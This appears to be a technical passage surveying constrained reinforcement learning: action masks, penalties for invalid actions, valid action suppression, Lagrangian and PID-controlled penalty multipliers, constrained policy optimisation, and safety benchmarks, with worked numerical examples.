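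The **generator mask** requires the permitted region to be a *zonotope*, which is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding arrows, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A regular hexagon, for example, needs three arrows. The network outputs the multipliers instead of the action's original coordinates, and any multipliers in that range give a permitted action. A complicated region can need many arrows, though, and therefore many outputs.

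The **distributional mask** is the closest to masking a list. It sets the bell curve to zero outside the region and renormalises the rest, as AlphaZero did with its legal moves. Its correct gradient has two parts:

∇log π(a|s) − ∇log Z

Z is the share of the original policy's probability that lies inside the permitted region. Stolz and colleagues could not compute the gradient of Z for their regions, so they treated Z as a constant. This is the continuous equivalent of using a mask to sample actions but leaving it out when computing the update.

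They tested the masks with PPO on four simulated tasks. The table shows the average return after training, over ten trained policies for each method:

| Task | Permitted share of actions | No mask | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal around an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| Stabilise a 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
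| Stabilise a 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker2D, a walking robot | 8% | 1.2 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not run |

All three masks beat unmasked training in every task where the researchers tested them. The ranking among the masks is less certain, because returns varied a lot between runs. In Walker2D, the episode ended whenever the robot drew too much power. More than 92% of possible actions did so, which explains why the unmasked learner made no progress. The researchers left the distributional mask out of that task because it took about 170 times as long to compute as ordinary PPO.

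Treating Z as a constant did little visible harm in these experiments. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, 2025) then tested the shortcut on harder versions of the obstacle task, where it mostly failed.

The shortcut can move the bell curve in the wrong direction. Suppose the curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the permitted actions lie between 1 and 2. About 14% of the curve falls in that range, and the average permitted action is about 1.38. The learner samples 1.2 and gets a good result. It should move the centre slightly down, because 1.2 is below that average and the correct slope is therefore about −0.18. The shortcut subtracts the original centre of 0 instead of 1.38, so it gives a slope of 1.2 and moves the centre up.

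When the permitted set is an interval for each motor, the correction has an exact formula, which Stolz and colleagues used. For other shapes, they fitted one box inside the region and another around it, and used the boxes to approximate Z. They tested PPO and *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying random. On the two- and three-dimensional obstacle tasks, both algorithms struggled or failed with the shortcut and did better with the corrected values. The one exception was PPO on the quadrotor with many-sided regions, where the shortcut did slightly better than the approximations.

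The outer box often gave the best training results, even though it gave a less accurate estimate of Z than the alternatives in a separate numerical test. Stolz and colleagues suggest that very small regions make Z so tiny that the calculation becomes unstable, and that overestimating Z helps. A ray mask avoids this problem because its update doesn't involve Z.

The ray mask moves even actions that were already permitted. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a version that changes only unsafe actions with one that shifts all actions smoothly. The smooth version produced better final policies, although the other version learned faster at first on an energy-management task. A smooth mapping therefore seems to matter more for learning than leaving safe actions unchanged.

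### When the mask is too strict

Suppose three actions in some state would lead to returns of 10, 6 and 4, and the mask wrongly removes the first. A policy gradient learner gets a zero gradient for that action. A value-based learner neither tries it nor counts it in a target. Both learn to choose the action that returns 6, and further training doesn't change this.

It is hard to notice that a mask is too strict. The learner's estimates for the two remaining actions can be accurate, and its returns level off just as they would under a correct mask. Designers may eventually discover that a mask is too loose because the learner does something forbidden, but a mask that is too strict causes no such incident.

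Strict masks can result from careful engineering as well as from a designer's bad guess about which actions are useful. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *X-Safe* that safety systems for robot arms often rely on simplified models of the robot. These models have to be conservative, which makes it hard to grasp an object in a cluttered space, where the arm must pass close to other things.

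Their alternative tests about a thousand sampled arm positions at a time in a detailed simulation and trims the region until few of them collide. A ray mask then keeps the arm's next movement inside the region. With their settings, a region that passes the test has at most a 0.5% chance of being more than 2% unsafe by volume. The policy lost less than half as much performance as it did under the best existing safeguard, but the guarantee is weaker than a strict proof of safety because a policy could still pick a movement from the unsafe share of the region.

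Designers can also start with a strict mask and loosen it as they gather data about the constraint. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) describes a method that sets the estimated boundary some distance inside the true one, so the first actions are safe but cautious. As this margin shrinks, the learner gains access to better actions. The method updates the boundary using measurements of the constraint, because rewards provide no information about actions the mask forbids.

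In simulation, designers can measure how much a mask lowers a learner's score by training a second learner without the restriction. Stolz and colleagues did this for Walker2D in 2024 by removing the power limit. The unrestricted learner scored slightly higher than the one with the ray mask, and it almost always used actions that the mask would have excluded. The mask was still justified because the limit represented a battery that could not deliver more power. If the designers had set the limit only because they guessed that large movements were useless, the same result would have shown that the guess was wrong.

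## What happens when illegal moves are penalised instead

Designers can also leave a forbidden action available and subtract points whenever the learner takes it. The learner can then discover that the action is sometimes worth taking, which a mask that is too strict prevents. But the penalty has to outweigh the benefit of breaking the rule without also discouraging useful actions.

### How large the penalty has to be

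A learner that gains g from a forbidden action refrains only if the expected penalty exceeds g. On the grid, where wading saves two steps, the penalty has to be above 2. If a sensor detects the water only one time in four, the penalty has to be above 8. Delay also raises the required penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that arrives ten steps after the action counts for only 35% of its value, so it has to be nearly three times as large.

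Sometimes a penalty of any size is enough to make an illegal move the worse choice. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose chess moves from a list in the prompt. A move from the list earns between 0 and 1, depending on a chess engine's evaluation. Any other answer earns a fixed penalty and ends the attempt, so it always scores below the worst move on the list.

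When a violation causes failure only later, the penalty threshold is harder to find, but it often exists. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that there is a finite threshold for systems with predictable dynamics and bounded rewards, provided that failure follows within a fixed number of steps once it is unavoidable. With any penalty above the threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can and earns as much reward as any safe policy could.

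The formula for a sufficient penalty includes the factor 1/γᵀ, where γ is the discount rate and T is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the failure. With a discount rate of 0.95, this factor is 1.7 for a delay of ten steps and 169 for a delay of a hundred. Designers often cannot calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, and Massiani and colleagues warn that choosing an enormous one instead can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

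A fixed penalty is also a poor way to allow a small amount of risk. In another of their examples, a forbidden action earns a reward of 1, and the designers accept a 10% chance that the learner takes it. The penalty arrives one step later, so a discount rate of 0.1 reduces it to a tenth of its size. The best policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 gives the same score, so nothing steers the learner towards 10%. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, gives a one-variable problem in which no fixed penalty weight produces the best solution within the limit. With a weight above 1, the solution stays further inside the limit than it needs to, which makes the result on the main objective substantially worse.

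### When the gain has no upper limit

No finite penalty can reliably prevent a forbidden action if the gain from that action can grow without limit. Balogh (2026) proves this in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, which explores Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI systems should have something like maternal instincts. In Balogh's simulated world, a network can either bring water to a thirsty person, for a reward of 3, or carry on with its own task and receive a penalty of c for letting the person go thirsty. The network prefers its own task once the reward for that task exceeds 3 + c. Even a penalty of 1,000 therefore fails when the task's reward exceeds 1,003.

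Balogh's Proposition 1 generalises this to learners that adjust the value of each action and then pick the action with the highest adjusted value. If a forbidden action's original value can be any number, subtracting a fixed c won't always rule the action out, because its value may still be the highest afterwards. Multiplying the value by a small positive fraction fails for the same reason. If the permitted actions keep their original values, the only adjustment that always works is to set the value of every forbidden action to minus infinity, which is a mask.

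The proposition also covers values that have a limit. If every action is worth between −M and M, a penalty works exactly when it is greater than 2M. In the worst case, the forbidden action is worth M and every permitted one is worth −M, so the penalty must exceed the difference. AlphaGo's games ended in +1 or −1, so a penalty above 2 would have been enough to deter a perfect player from illegal moves. In a task scored by profit, the designers may not know any such limit.

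Balogh gives an alternative that needs no infinite numbers. It maps the values of permitted actions into the range from 1 to 2 and those of forbidden actions into the range from 0 to 1, keeping the order within each group, so the learner always picks a permitted action. This is still a hard constraint, because the system has to know which actions are forbidden before it chooses.

According to Zhang and colleagues, as the penalty in their chess task grows towards infinity, the best policy gives moves outside the permitted list zero probability, just as a mask would. But a learner has to find that policy by trial and error, and a large penalty may also make it less likely to choose permitted moves.

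### A comparison in a small strategy game

Huang and Ontañón also compared masks with penalties in their 2020 experiments on the harvesting game. Harvesting a resource and returning it to base earn one point each, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Some agents had a mask, while others lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action, again with four runs of 500,000 steps per setting. The table shows the average return over the last ten episodes:

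| Map | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| 10×10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| 16×16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40.00 |
| 24×24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 40.00 |

The penalised agents matched the masked ones only on the smallest map, with a penalty of 0.01. Even there, they took 14.32% of the training run to reach a return of 40, compared with 8.67% for the masked agents. On the larger maps, none of the penalties tested gave an average return above 1.

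The penalties were large enough to teach the agents to follow the rule. The game discards an invalid action, so the agent gains nothing from it and any positive penalty is above the threshold. On the three larger maps, agents with no penalty tried to command an invalid cell between 90 and 198 times per episode. With a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1, they did so at most 0.02 times, but they did not learn to harvest. An agent can avoid invalid cells without harvesting by selecting its own base at every step and ordering it to do nothing.

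Penalising invalid moves can favour doing nothing, because an agent that selects a valid unit and leaves it idle incurs no penalty. On the 24×24 map, an agent that picks cells at random makes about 199 invalid picks in 200 steps. With a penalty of 1, it loses about 199 points per episode, while its first successful harvest and return earn only 2. With a penalty of 0.01, it loses about 2 points, which is still enough to cancel out that first reward.

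Huang and Ontañón emphasise that penalised agents were slow to find their first reward. On the 10×10 map, this took 1.57% of training with a penalty of 0.01 and 3.43% with a penalty of 1, or about 7,900 and 17,000 steps. (Their text gives the 3.43% for the smaller penalty, but their table gives it for the larger one.) Masked agents took about 250 steps. The delay can't fully explain why the penalised agents did not learn to earn rewards regularly, because they still had more than 96% of their training left after finding the first one.

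The mask covered only two parts of each action, the unit to command and the target to attack. Masked agents could still order a worker to harvest in a direction with nothing to collect, and had to learn from experience not to. Even an incomplete mask was enough in this game. The evidence against penalties is more limited, since it comes from one simple task, short training runs and three nonzero penalty sizes that stayed fixed during training.

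A comparison like this is unfair to penalties if they are subtracted from the reported score, because that makes the penalised agents look worse. Huang and Ontañón seem to have left them out of the score. On the largest map, agents with a penalty of 1 per invalid pick made about 50 such picks per episode, yet their average return was 0.00 rather than about −50.

Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, did not test penalties, partly for this reason and partly because they expected penalties to shift the learner's effort from scheduling factory jobs to learning which actions were valid. When their unmasked learner chose an invalid action, the environment replaced it with a random valid one and gave no penalty. Over five million steps on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the unmasked learner learned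 less steadily than a masked one and finished with a lower reward.

### Why the learner avoids actions it will need

Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the failure of unmasked training to an effect they measured in Craftax and call *valid action suppression*. Useless attempts to descend where there was no staircase made the learner less likely to descend when it was on one. Until the learner visits the states where it needs the action, it has no experience to correct the mistake.

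Their analysis starts from the last layer of the policy network, where the state has become a list of numbers, or *features*. Each action has one weight per feature, and its logit is the sum of each feature times its weight. Suppose a corridor has the features (1, 0) and a staircase has (0.8, 0.6). The learner tries to descend in the corridor and wastes a step. The update reduces the first weight for descending by 1, which lowers that action's logit by 1 in the corridor and by 0.8 on the staircase. If the staircase had the features (0, 1) instead, the logit for descending there would not change.

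The theorem concerns an action that is invalid in every state the learner has visited so far, but valid in a state it has not yet reached. It needs two conditions:

- In the visited states, the invalid action is worse than the policy's average action.
- The features of the unvisited state overlap with those of the visited states, so that lowering the action's logit in the visited states also lowers it in the unvisited one.

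If the policy starts out giving each of n actions the same probability, the action's probability in the unvisited state is at most

exp(−K) / n

where K is the total amount by which training has lowered its logit there. With ten actions and K = 3, the probability falls from 0.1 to at most 0.005. When the learner finally reaches the state, it tries the action about once in 200 visits instead of once in ten. The bound holds because the changes to all the logits add up to zero. If one logit falls, the others rise on balance, and the total that the softmax divides by can't fall below its starting value.

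The first condition is stricter here than in the original theorem, which requires only that the invalid action be worse than the best valid one, and that is not enough. Suppose three equally likely actions are worth 10, 5 and −6, and the one worth 5 is invalid. It is better than the average of 3, so the expected update makes it more likely. This could happen in a dangerous state, where wasting a step is better than most valid moves.

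The bound is exponential in K, but K does not grow at a constant rate. Each decrease is proportional to the action's remaining probability in the visited states, so the decreases get smaller as the learner stops trying the action. The theorem also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas a deep network changes them during training.

Many algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for staying random. Zabounidis and colleagues show that this keeps the probability from reaching zero, but the lower bound they prove can be extremely small. It is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ when the largest reward is 1, the discount rate is 0.99 and the bonus weight is 0.01. A larger bonus raises the bound, but it also keeps the policy more random where it has already learned what to do.

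The experiments show the predicted fall in two games. In Craftax, the probability of descending on a staircase stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. Early in training, the unmasked learner chose a valid action in fewer than 15% of steps. In a MiniHack task about getting through a series of rooms, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from about 0.09 to below 0.001.

Craftax ignores invalid actions without penalising them, and the learner earns nothing for that step, so a wasted step is enough to cause suppression. The MiniHack task subtracts 0.01 by default. A penalty should speed up suppression because it makes the invalid action look even worse compared with the average.

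Suppression mostly delayed learning in these games. After a billion frames of Craftax, the largest network had an average return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. The gap was wider for the simplest network, which averaged 26.9 without a mask and 30.4 with one. In the MiniHack task, one type of network reached the maximum return after 29% of training without a mask and 16% with one.

Huang and Ontañón's training runs were 2,000 times shorter than those in Craftax, so their penalised agents may not have had time to recover. Suppression would also fit those agents' behaviour. The base never moves, so its cell is always a valid pick, but a worker moves into cells that were mostly invalid picks until it arrived. An agent that has learned to avoid those cells will struggle to keep commanding the worker. Nobody has tested this explanation in that game.

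### The case for penalties

With a penalty, the system only has to find out whether the action the learner chose was valid, rather than check every possible action in advance, and the environment often reveals this anyway. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives the example of a program that refines the design of a building step by step. Checking whether one change satisfies the project's constraints may take extensive simulation, so checking every possible change before each step would take far too much computation.

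Reboul and colleagues consider penalties a bad way to learn the rule, because a penalty combines a fixed fact, whether the action is allowed, with a noisy return. Suppose a violation subtracts 5 points, while the rest of the return varies by 20 points between episodes for unrelated reasons. The learner may need many violations to detect the effect of the penalty, even though the first one already showed that the action was invalid in that state. They argue for recording what each attempt reveals about the rule separately from the reward, so that the learner never has to repeat a known violation.

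Training without a mask also teaches the network something about when actions are valid. Zabounidis and colleagues tested this by removing the mask after training. In Craftax, the masked learner's average return dropped from 45.6 to −0.9, roughly what an agent would score if it achieved nothing and lost its health. The unmasked learner still scored 43.9, since it had never relied on a mask. In the MiniHack task, the same type of masked learner dropped from 1.0 to 0.3. Craftax has no penalty for invalid actions, so its result is better evidence for letting the learner make mistakes than for penalising them.

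Huang and Ontañón found a smaller drop when they removed the mask in their strategy game. Without it, the agents' average return was 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where they chose about 150 invalid actions per episode. On the three larger maps, they still did much better than any agent trained with penalties, but on the smallest map, the agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 did better. How much a masked network depends on its mask therefore varies a lot between tasks, and designers who plan to remove the mask should test the policy without it first.

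A penalty can also apply to the network's probabilities instead of its actions. Lassoued and colleagues add to the training loss a constant times the total probability that the policy gives to invalid actions. If that probability is 0.3 and the constant is 2, the added term is 0.6. Training can then lower the probability without the learner ever taking an invalid action. But this method needs the full list of invalid actions in every training state, so it loses the advantage of not having to check which actions are invalid. It may also cause suppression, since it lowers the same shared weights. Lassoued and colleagues do not report separate results for this method, so it is unclear how well the network learns the rule.

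Simple penalties can do well when the aim is a safe final policy and violations during training are acceptable. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalties produced useful policies that met the safety constraints, and did better than an algorithm designed for constrained problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Finding it by hand can take many training runs, which is one reason to adapt the penalty's weight during training.

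## Safety budgets and learned penalties

Designers can set a *budget*, the amount of harm they will tolerate, and let the training algorithm set the penalty, so they don't have to search for the right penalty by hand. The algorithm raises the penalty while the learner exceeds the budget and lowers it when the learner stays below.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has a cost c at each step as well as a reward r. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, look for the policy π that maximises the expected return J(π) while keeping the expected cost J_C(π) within a limit d:

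J(π) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ r_t ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ c_t ] ≤ d

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. If it is small and the designers know all its probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy. With a neural network and an unknown environment, researchers usually turn the limit into a penalty by forming the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. The learner changes π to maximize L, while the algorithm changes λ to minimize it. If a policy's cost is above d, raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the cost is below d, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. While λ stays fixed, the learner solves an ordinary problem with reward r − λc, as it would under a fixed penalty.

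On the grid with the shallow water, suppose an episode with wading has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1. Wading adds 2 to the return, so the best policy always wades if λ is below 2 and never wades if it is above 2. No fixed penalty can make the robot wade in 10% of episodes, but a penalty that keeps changing can produce that average over time.

### How violations raise the penalty

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost Ĉ and updates the multiplier:

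λ_new = max(0, λ_old + α · (Ĉ − d))

The step size α controls how quickly the penalty responds, and the maximum keeps it from turning into a reward for causing harm. With a budget of 25, a step size of 0.05 and a multiplier that starts at 0, four batches might go as follows:

| Measured cost | Excess over budget | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 10 | 1.50 |
| 28 | 3 | 1.65 |
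| 25 | 0 | 1.65 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". The multiplier rises only when the learner exceeds its budget. In this example, the learner collected its first batch with no penalty, and the multiplier reached 1.65 after a total excess of 33. Whatever the order of the costs, raising the multiplier from 0 to 1.65 with a step size of 0.05 requires a total excess of at least 1.65 / 0.05 = 33, added up over the batches. A step size of 0.01 would require at least 165.

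A larger step size reduces this total but makes the multiplier overshoot. Suppose the robot on the grid responds perfectly to each new penalty, and α is 0.1. A batch in which it always wades raises λ by 0.09, and a batch in which it never wades lowers λ by 0.01. Once λ is near 2, the robot wades throughout one batch and not at all in the next nine. Its cost over the ten batches averages 0.1, which equals the budget, although each policy wades in either every episode or none. A neural network changes more gradually, so its cost swings less widely around the budget.

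The theory allows for such swings. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov*, prove that the excess cost, averaged over K training episodes, is at most a constant divided by √K. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore halves the bound. The proof assumes that each policy comes reasonably close to the best response to the current penalty, and it uses expected costs rather than noisy measurements. The bound does not guarantee that any particular policy, including the last, is within its budget.

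Solving for the multiplier exactly at every step would make the swings worse. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the exact solution is 0 when the cost is below the budget and the largest allowed value when the cost is above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces this all-or-nothing response with a graded one, which a short numerical search can find. The method met its average-cost budget in all six test settings.

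### What an average leaves out

A budget on expected cost does not limit the cost of any single run. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one run out of 100 and none in the others has an average cost of 1, so it meets a budget of 1. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every run meets the same budget, and the Lagrangian penalizes the two equally.

If costs are never negative, a budget of d also limits how often bad runs occur, because the chance that a run costs x or more is at most d/x. With a budget of 1, at most 1% of runs can cost 100 or more, so the policy above has as many such runs as the budget permits. This bound is weak when designers add minor and major harms together. If a scratch costs 1 and an injury costs 1,000, a budget of 25 allows an injury in one run out of 40. A separate, much smaller budget for injuries prevents the learner from accepting more injuries in exchange for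 fewer scratches.

Rare harms are also hard to measure. Suppose the algorithm updates the multiplier after every 20 runs. The policy that has a cost of 100 in one run out of 100 will show no cost in about 82% of those batches. After each of these batches, the algorithm lowers the penalty, although the policy is no safer. When a batch includes such a run, its average cost jumps to at least 5 and the penalty rises sharply. Larger batches make the estimate steadier but require more runs of a policy that may be unsafe.

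Designers can assign a cost of 1 to any run with a violation and 0 to the rest. The expected cost is then the probability that a run has a violation, so the budget limits that probability. This still allows some runs to have violations, and it treats a run with ten violations the same as a run with one.

### Reacting sooner to violations

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the swings by treating training as a feedback loop, in which the policy determines the cost, the cost changes the multiplier, and the multiplier changes the policy. Engineers call the plain update *integral* control because the penalty depends on the accumulated excess. The penalty therefore starts low, when the cost is highest, and stays high for a while after the cost has fallen.

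*PID* control adds two faster terms. The *proportional* term depends on the present excess, and the *derivative* term depends on how fast the excess is changing. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced PID control of the multiplier in 2020. With e as the latest excess, the formula is:

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past and present e) + K_D · (latest change in e))

The three constants K set the strength of each term. For the costs in the table, with K_I and K_P both at 0.05 and the derivative term switched off, the multiplier is 2.00, 2.00, 1.80 and 1.65, compared with 1.00, 1.50, 1.65 and 1.65 under the plain update. The first multiplier is twice as large, and the difference shrinks to zero as the cost reaches its budget. If the cost then jumped back to 35, the plain update would give 2.15, while PID control with K_D also at 0.05 would give 3.15.

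Zhang and colleagues' own method, ADRC, makes two further changes. It starts with a loose budget near the learner's present cost and tightens it smoothly to the real one. It also estimates how much the cost is drifting for other reasons, such as changes in the policy, and adjusts the penalty to cancel that drift. The table gives the share of training in which PPO exceeded its limit on two simulated driving tasks:

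| Multiplier update | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68% | 81% |
| PID | 62% | 72% |
| ADRC | 42% | 47% |

The standard deviations across runs were 11 to 25 percentage points, so the small gain from PID is uncertain. Even with the best of the three updates, the learner was over its limit for more than 40% of training.

Violations also continued after training, and reporting only the average cost would have hidden most of the problem. On a swimming task, the final policy from PPO with PID control had an average cost of 22.4 but exceeded its limit 28% of the time. With ADRC, the average was 16.8 and the policy exceeded the limit 14% of the time.

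### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay close to its budget, including the early ones. Their method, *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), checks the predicted cost of an update before making it. It has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate, from the recorded steps, how a small change in action probabilities would affect return and cost.
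2. Find the change that raises the estimated return most, while keeping the estimated cost within d and the KL divergence from the current policy within a small limit δ.
3. Adopt the new policy and repeat.

CPO limits each update to a small KL divergence from the current policy because its estimates come from states that the current policy visits. A very different policy would visit other states, where those estimates could be badly wrong.

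Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on the cost of the new policy:

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. The limit can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in this case. The limit is informative only when ε is very small. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep every policy strictly within its budget if the first policy was, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

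In recent tests, CPO often ended up slightly over budget. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports CPO's final costs on several robot tasks with a limit of 25, including 28.1 for a hopping robot and 33.3 for a car that has to press buttons. *SteinGate* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit during training. CPO can exceed the limit despite the theorem because it has to estimate costs from samples and solve its update approximately.

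### Learned cost estimates

Both CPO and the Lagrangian methods need a way to attribute cost to individual actions. They usually train a second network for this, called a *cost critic* or *safety critic*. It estimates Q_C(s,a), the total future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Training moves each estimate towards the cost just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next state, in the same way as for rewards.

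The learner can then compare actions by Q(s,a) − λ · Q_C(s,a). In the grid's start cell, "right" has a return of 48 and a cost of 1, and "up" has a return of 46 and a cost of 0. The learner picks "right" when λ = 1.5, since it scores 46.5 against 46 for "up", but picks "up" when λ = 2.5, which lowers the score of "right" to 45.5. The critic lets the learner assign the cost to the move that caused it, even when the harm comes many steps later.

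A critic's mistakes also affect the multiplier. If the critic estimates the cost of wading at 0.5 instead of 1, the robot keeps wading until λ reaches 4 rather than 2. The multiplier eventually reaches 4 because the algorithm updates it from measured costs rather than the critic's estimates, but with the earlier settings this takes more than 20 extra batches of wading. The larger multiplier also doubles the penalty for actions whose cost the critic estimated correctly, so the learner may avoid them more than it should.

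*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested soft actor-critic with a cost critic and a multiplier on four simulated tasks. Soft actor-critic kept its cost within the limit of 25 on all four. On two of them, its cost settled far below the limit, at 5.4 and 0.4, and it earned less reward than PPO with a multiplier. On a third task, in which a humanoid robot moves under a low ceiling, it earned 4,988 points, compared with PPO's 2,719.

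Designers can also use a learned critic to mask actions whose estimated cost is too high, but this mask is only as reliable as the critic.

### From Safety Gym to recent benchmarks

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing these methods. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The environment reports reward and cost separately, so researchers can see whether a method got its reward by causing more harm. Belouadah and colleagues cite the Safety Gym finding that simple methods can perform as well as or better than more complicated ones like CPO. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, made PPO with a multiplier a standard baseline.

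Tomilin and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every method for 500 million steps, usually ten times per task, and called a final policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table shows on how many of the eight tasks four of the methods were safe:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 | 1 | 0 |
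| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 |

A fixed penalty worked almost as well as a learned multiplier on the easy tasks and much worse on the hard ones. The multiplier could rise when a task offered more ways to incur cost. PPO with a multiplier gave up reward for safety, and it had the highest reward of any safe method in only two of the 24 cases. P3O, which also raises a penalty when the learner exceeds its limit, had the highest reward of any safe method in eight cases but was safe in only 71% of the 24.

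These figures describe policies after training. On the easiest version of a task that limits a humanoid's speed, all the methods that Tomilin and colleagues examined finished within the budget, though all except one had exceeded it during training. P3O's excess on that task, averaged over all of training, was larger than the budget itself. During training, PID control produced smaller violations than the plain multiplier on every task where either method had any.

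*SteinGate* reports less favourable results for multipliers, with PPO and TRPO (an older algorithm that also limits the size of each update) staying above the cost limit. Much of the disagreement with the table above may come from timing, because *SteinGate*'s results cover the course of training and the table covers the end of it. Belouadah and colleagues' results fall in between. PPO with a multiplier finished above 25 on four of their nine tasks, with costs ranging from 22.0 to 30.5. Their own method, which adds a stronger correction whenever the learner is over its limit, finished below 25 on all nine. They report interquartile means, which are a sensible way to summarise reward. For safety, though, the highest costs matter most, and interquartile means leave out the highest quarter of results.

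*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a penalty multiplier with a hard override on the same rule. The learners controlled simulated machines and chose how long to wait between control updates. One version replaced any action that a one-step prediction showed to be unsafe, so it had no violations by construction. The other penalised the same actions through the multiplier. On a quadrotor, the penalised version had a violation rate of up to 35.4% at its best point in training and ended at 59.4%. On a pendulum, its final rate averaged 43.5% with a standard deviation of 48.6 points, so some runs must have broken the rule almost constantly while others hardly broke it.

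### Combining a mask with a multiplier

The same system can have some limits that suit a mask and others that suit a budget. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Carer and Abdin, 2026) simulates a spacecraft that chooses among 100 viewpoints to photograph a navigation satellite. The spacecraft has limited fuel and should stay at least 30 metres from the satellite's centre.

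Before each move, the program calculates the thrust needed to reach each viewpoint, and the mask removes those that need too much for a single manoeuvre or more fuel than remains. A PID multiplier handles the risk of flying too close, which is uncertain because the spacecraft has only a noisy estimate of its position and its engine does not fire exactly as commanded. Each transfer between viewpoints counts as 1 if its actual path enters the 30-metre zone and 0 otherwise, and the budget limits the average.

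With a budget of 2%, the untrained policy entered the zone in about one in three transfers. The multiplier rose to about 0.45, then settled near 0.38, and the violation rate fell below the budget after roughly a third of training. Final policies entered the zone in 0.5% of transfers when trained with a budget of 1% or 2%, 1.9% with a budget of 5%, 3.3% with 10% and 13.3% with 20%. All photographed about 98% of the visible surface. With only the fuel mask, a policy that picked at random from the permitted viewpoints entered the zone in 33% of transfers.

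Carer and Abdin also compared the 2% policy with a simple planner that kept a fixed safety margin of 5 metres. The planner entered the zone in 1.14% of transfers, more than twice the learned policy's 0.47%. The difference per inspection is smaller because the learned policy made about 25 transfers and the planner about 19. If violations are independent, around 11% of the learned policy's inspections include at least one, compared with 20% of the planner's. A wider margin might have eliminated the difference, but Carer and Abdin tested only the 5-metre margin.

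Jeong and colleagues use both a mask and multipliers to enforce the same limits. They simulate a mobile phone network with three base stations and 20 users over 10,000 time slots. Each station may be on for at most 6,000 slots, and each user may switch stations at most 149 times. These limits must hold in every run. They train the policy without the mask so that overruns can raise the multipliers. When the trained policy runs, the mask switches off any station without enough energy left for another slot and stops a user with no switches left from requesting a different station.

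Their proof starts with a station that has a positive energy allowance. The mask lets the station turn on only if the remaining allowance covers the energy it would use in that slot, so the allowance can't become negative in one step. The same argument applies to every later step, whatever the policy does and however the radio conditions change, and it also works for user switches. The mask needs only a running total and how much of the allowance the next action will use, which is known in advance, so it doesn't need a model of the radio environment. If an action's effect on the allowance appears only later, a mask needs some way to predict it.

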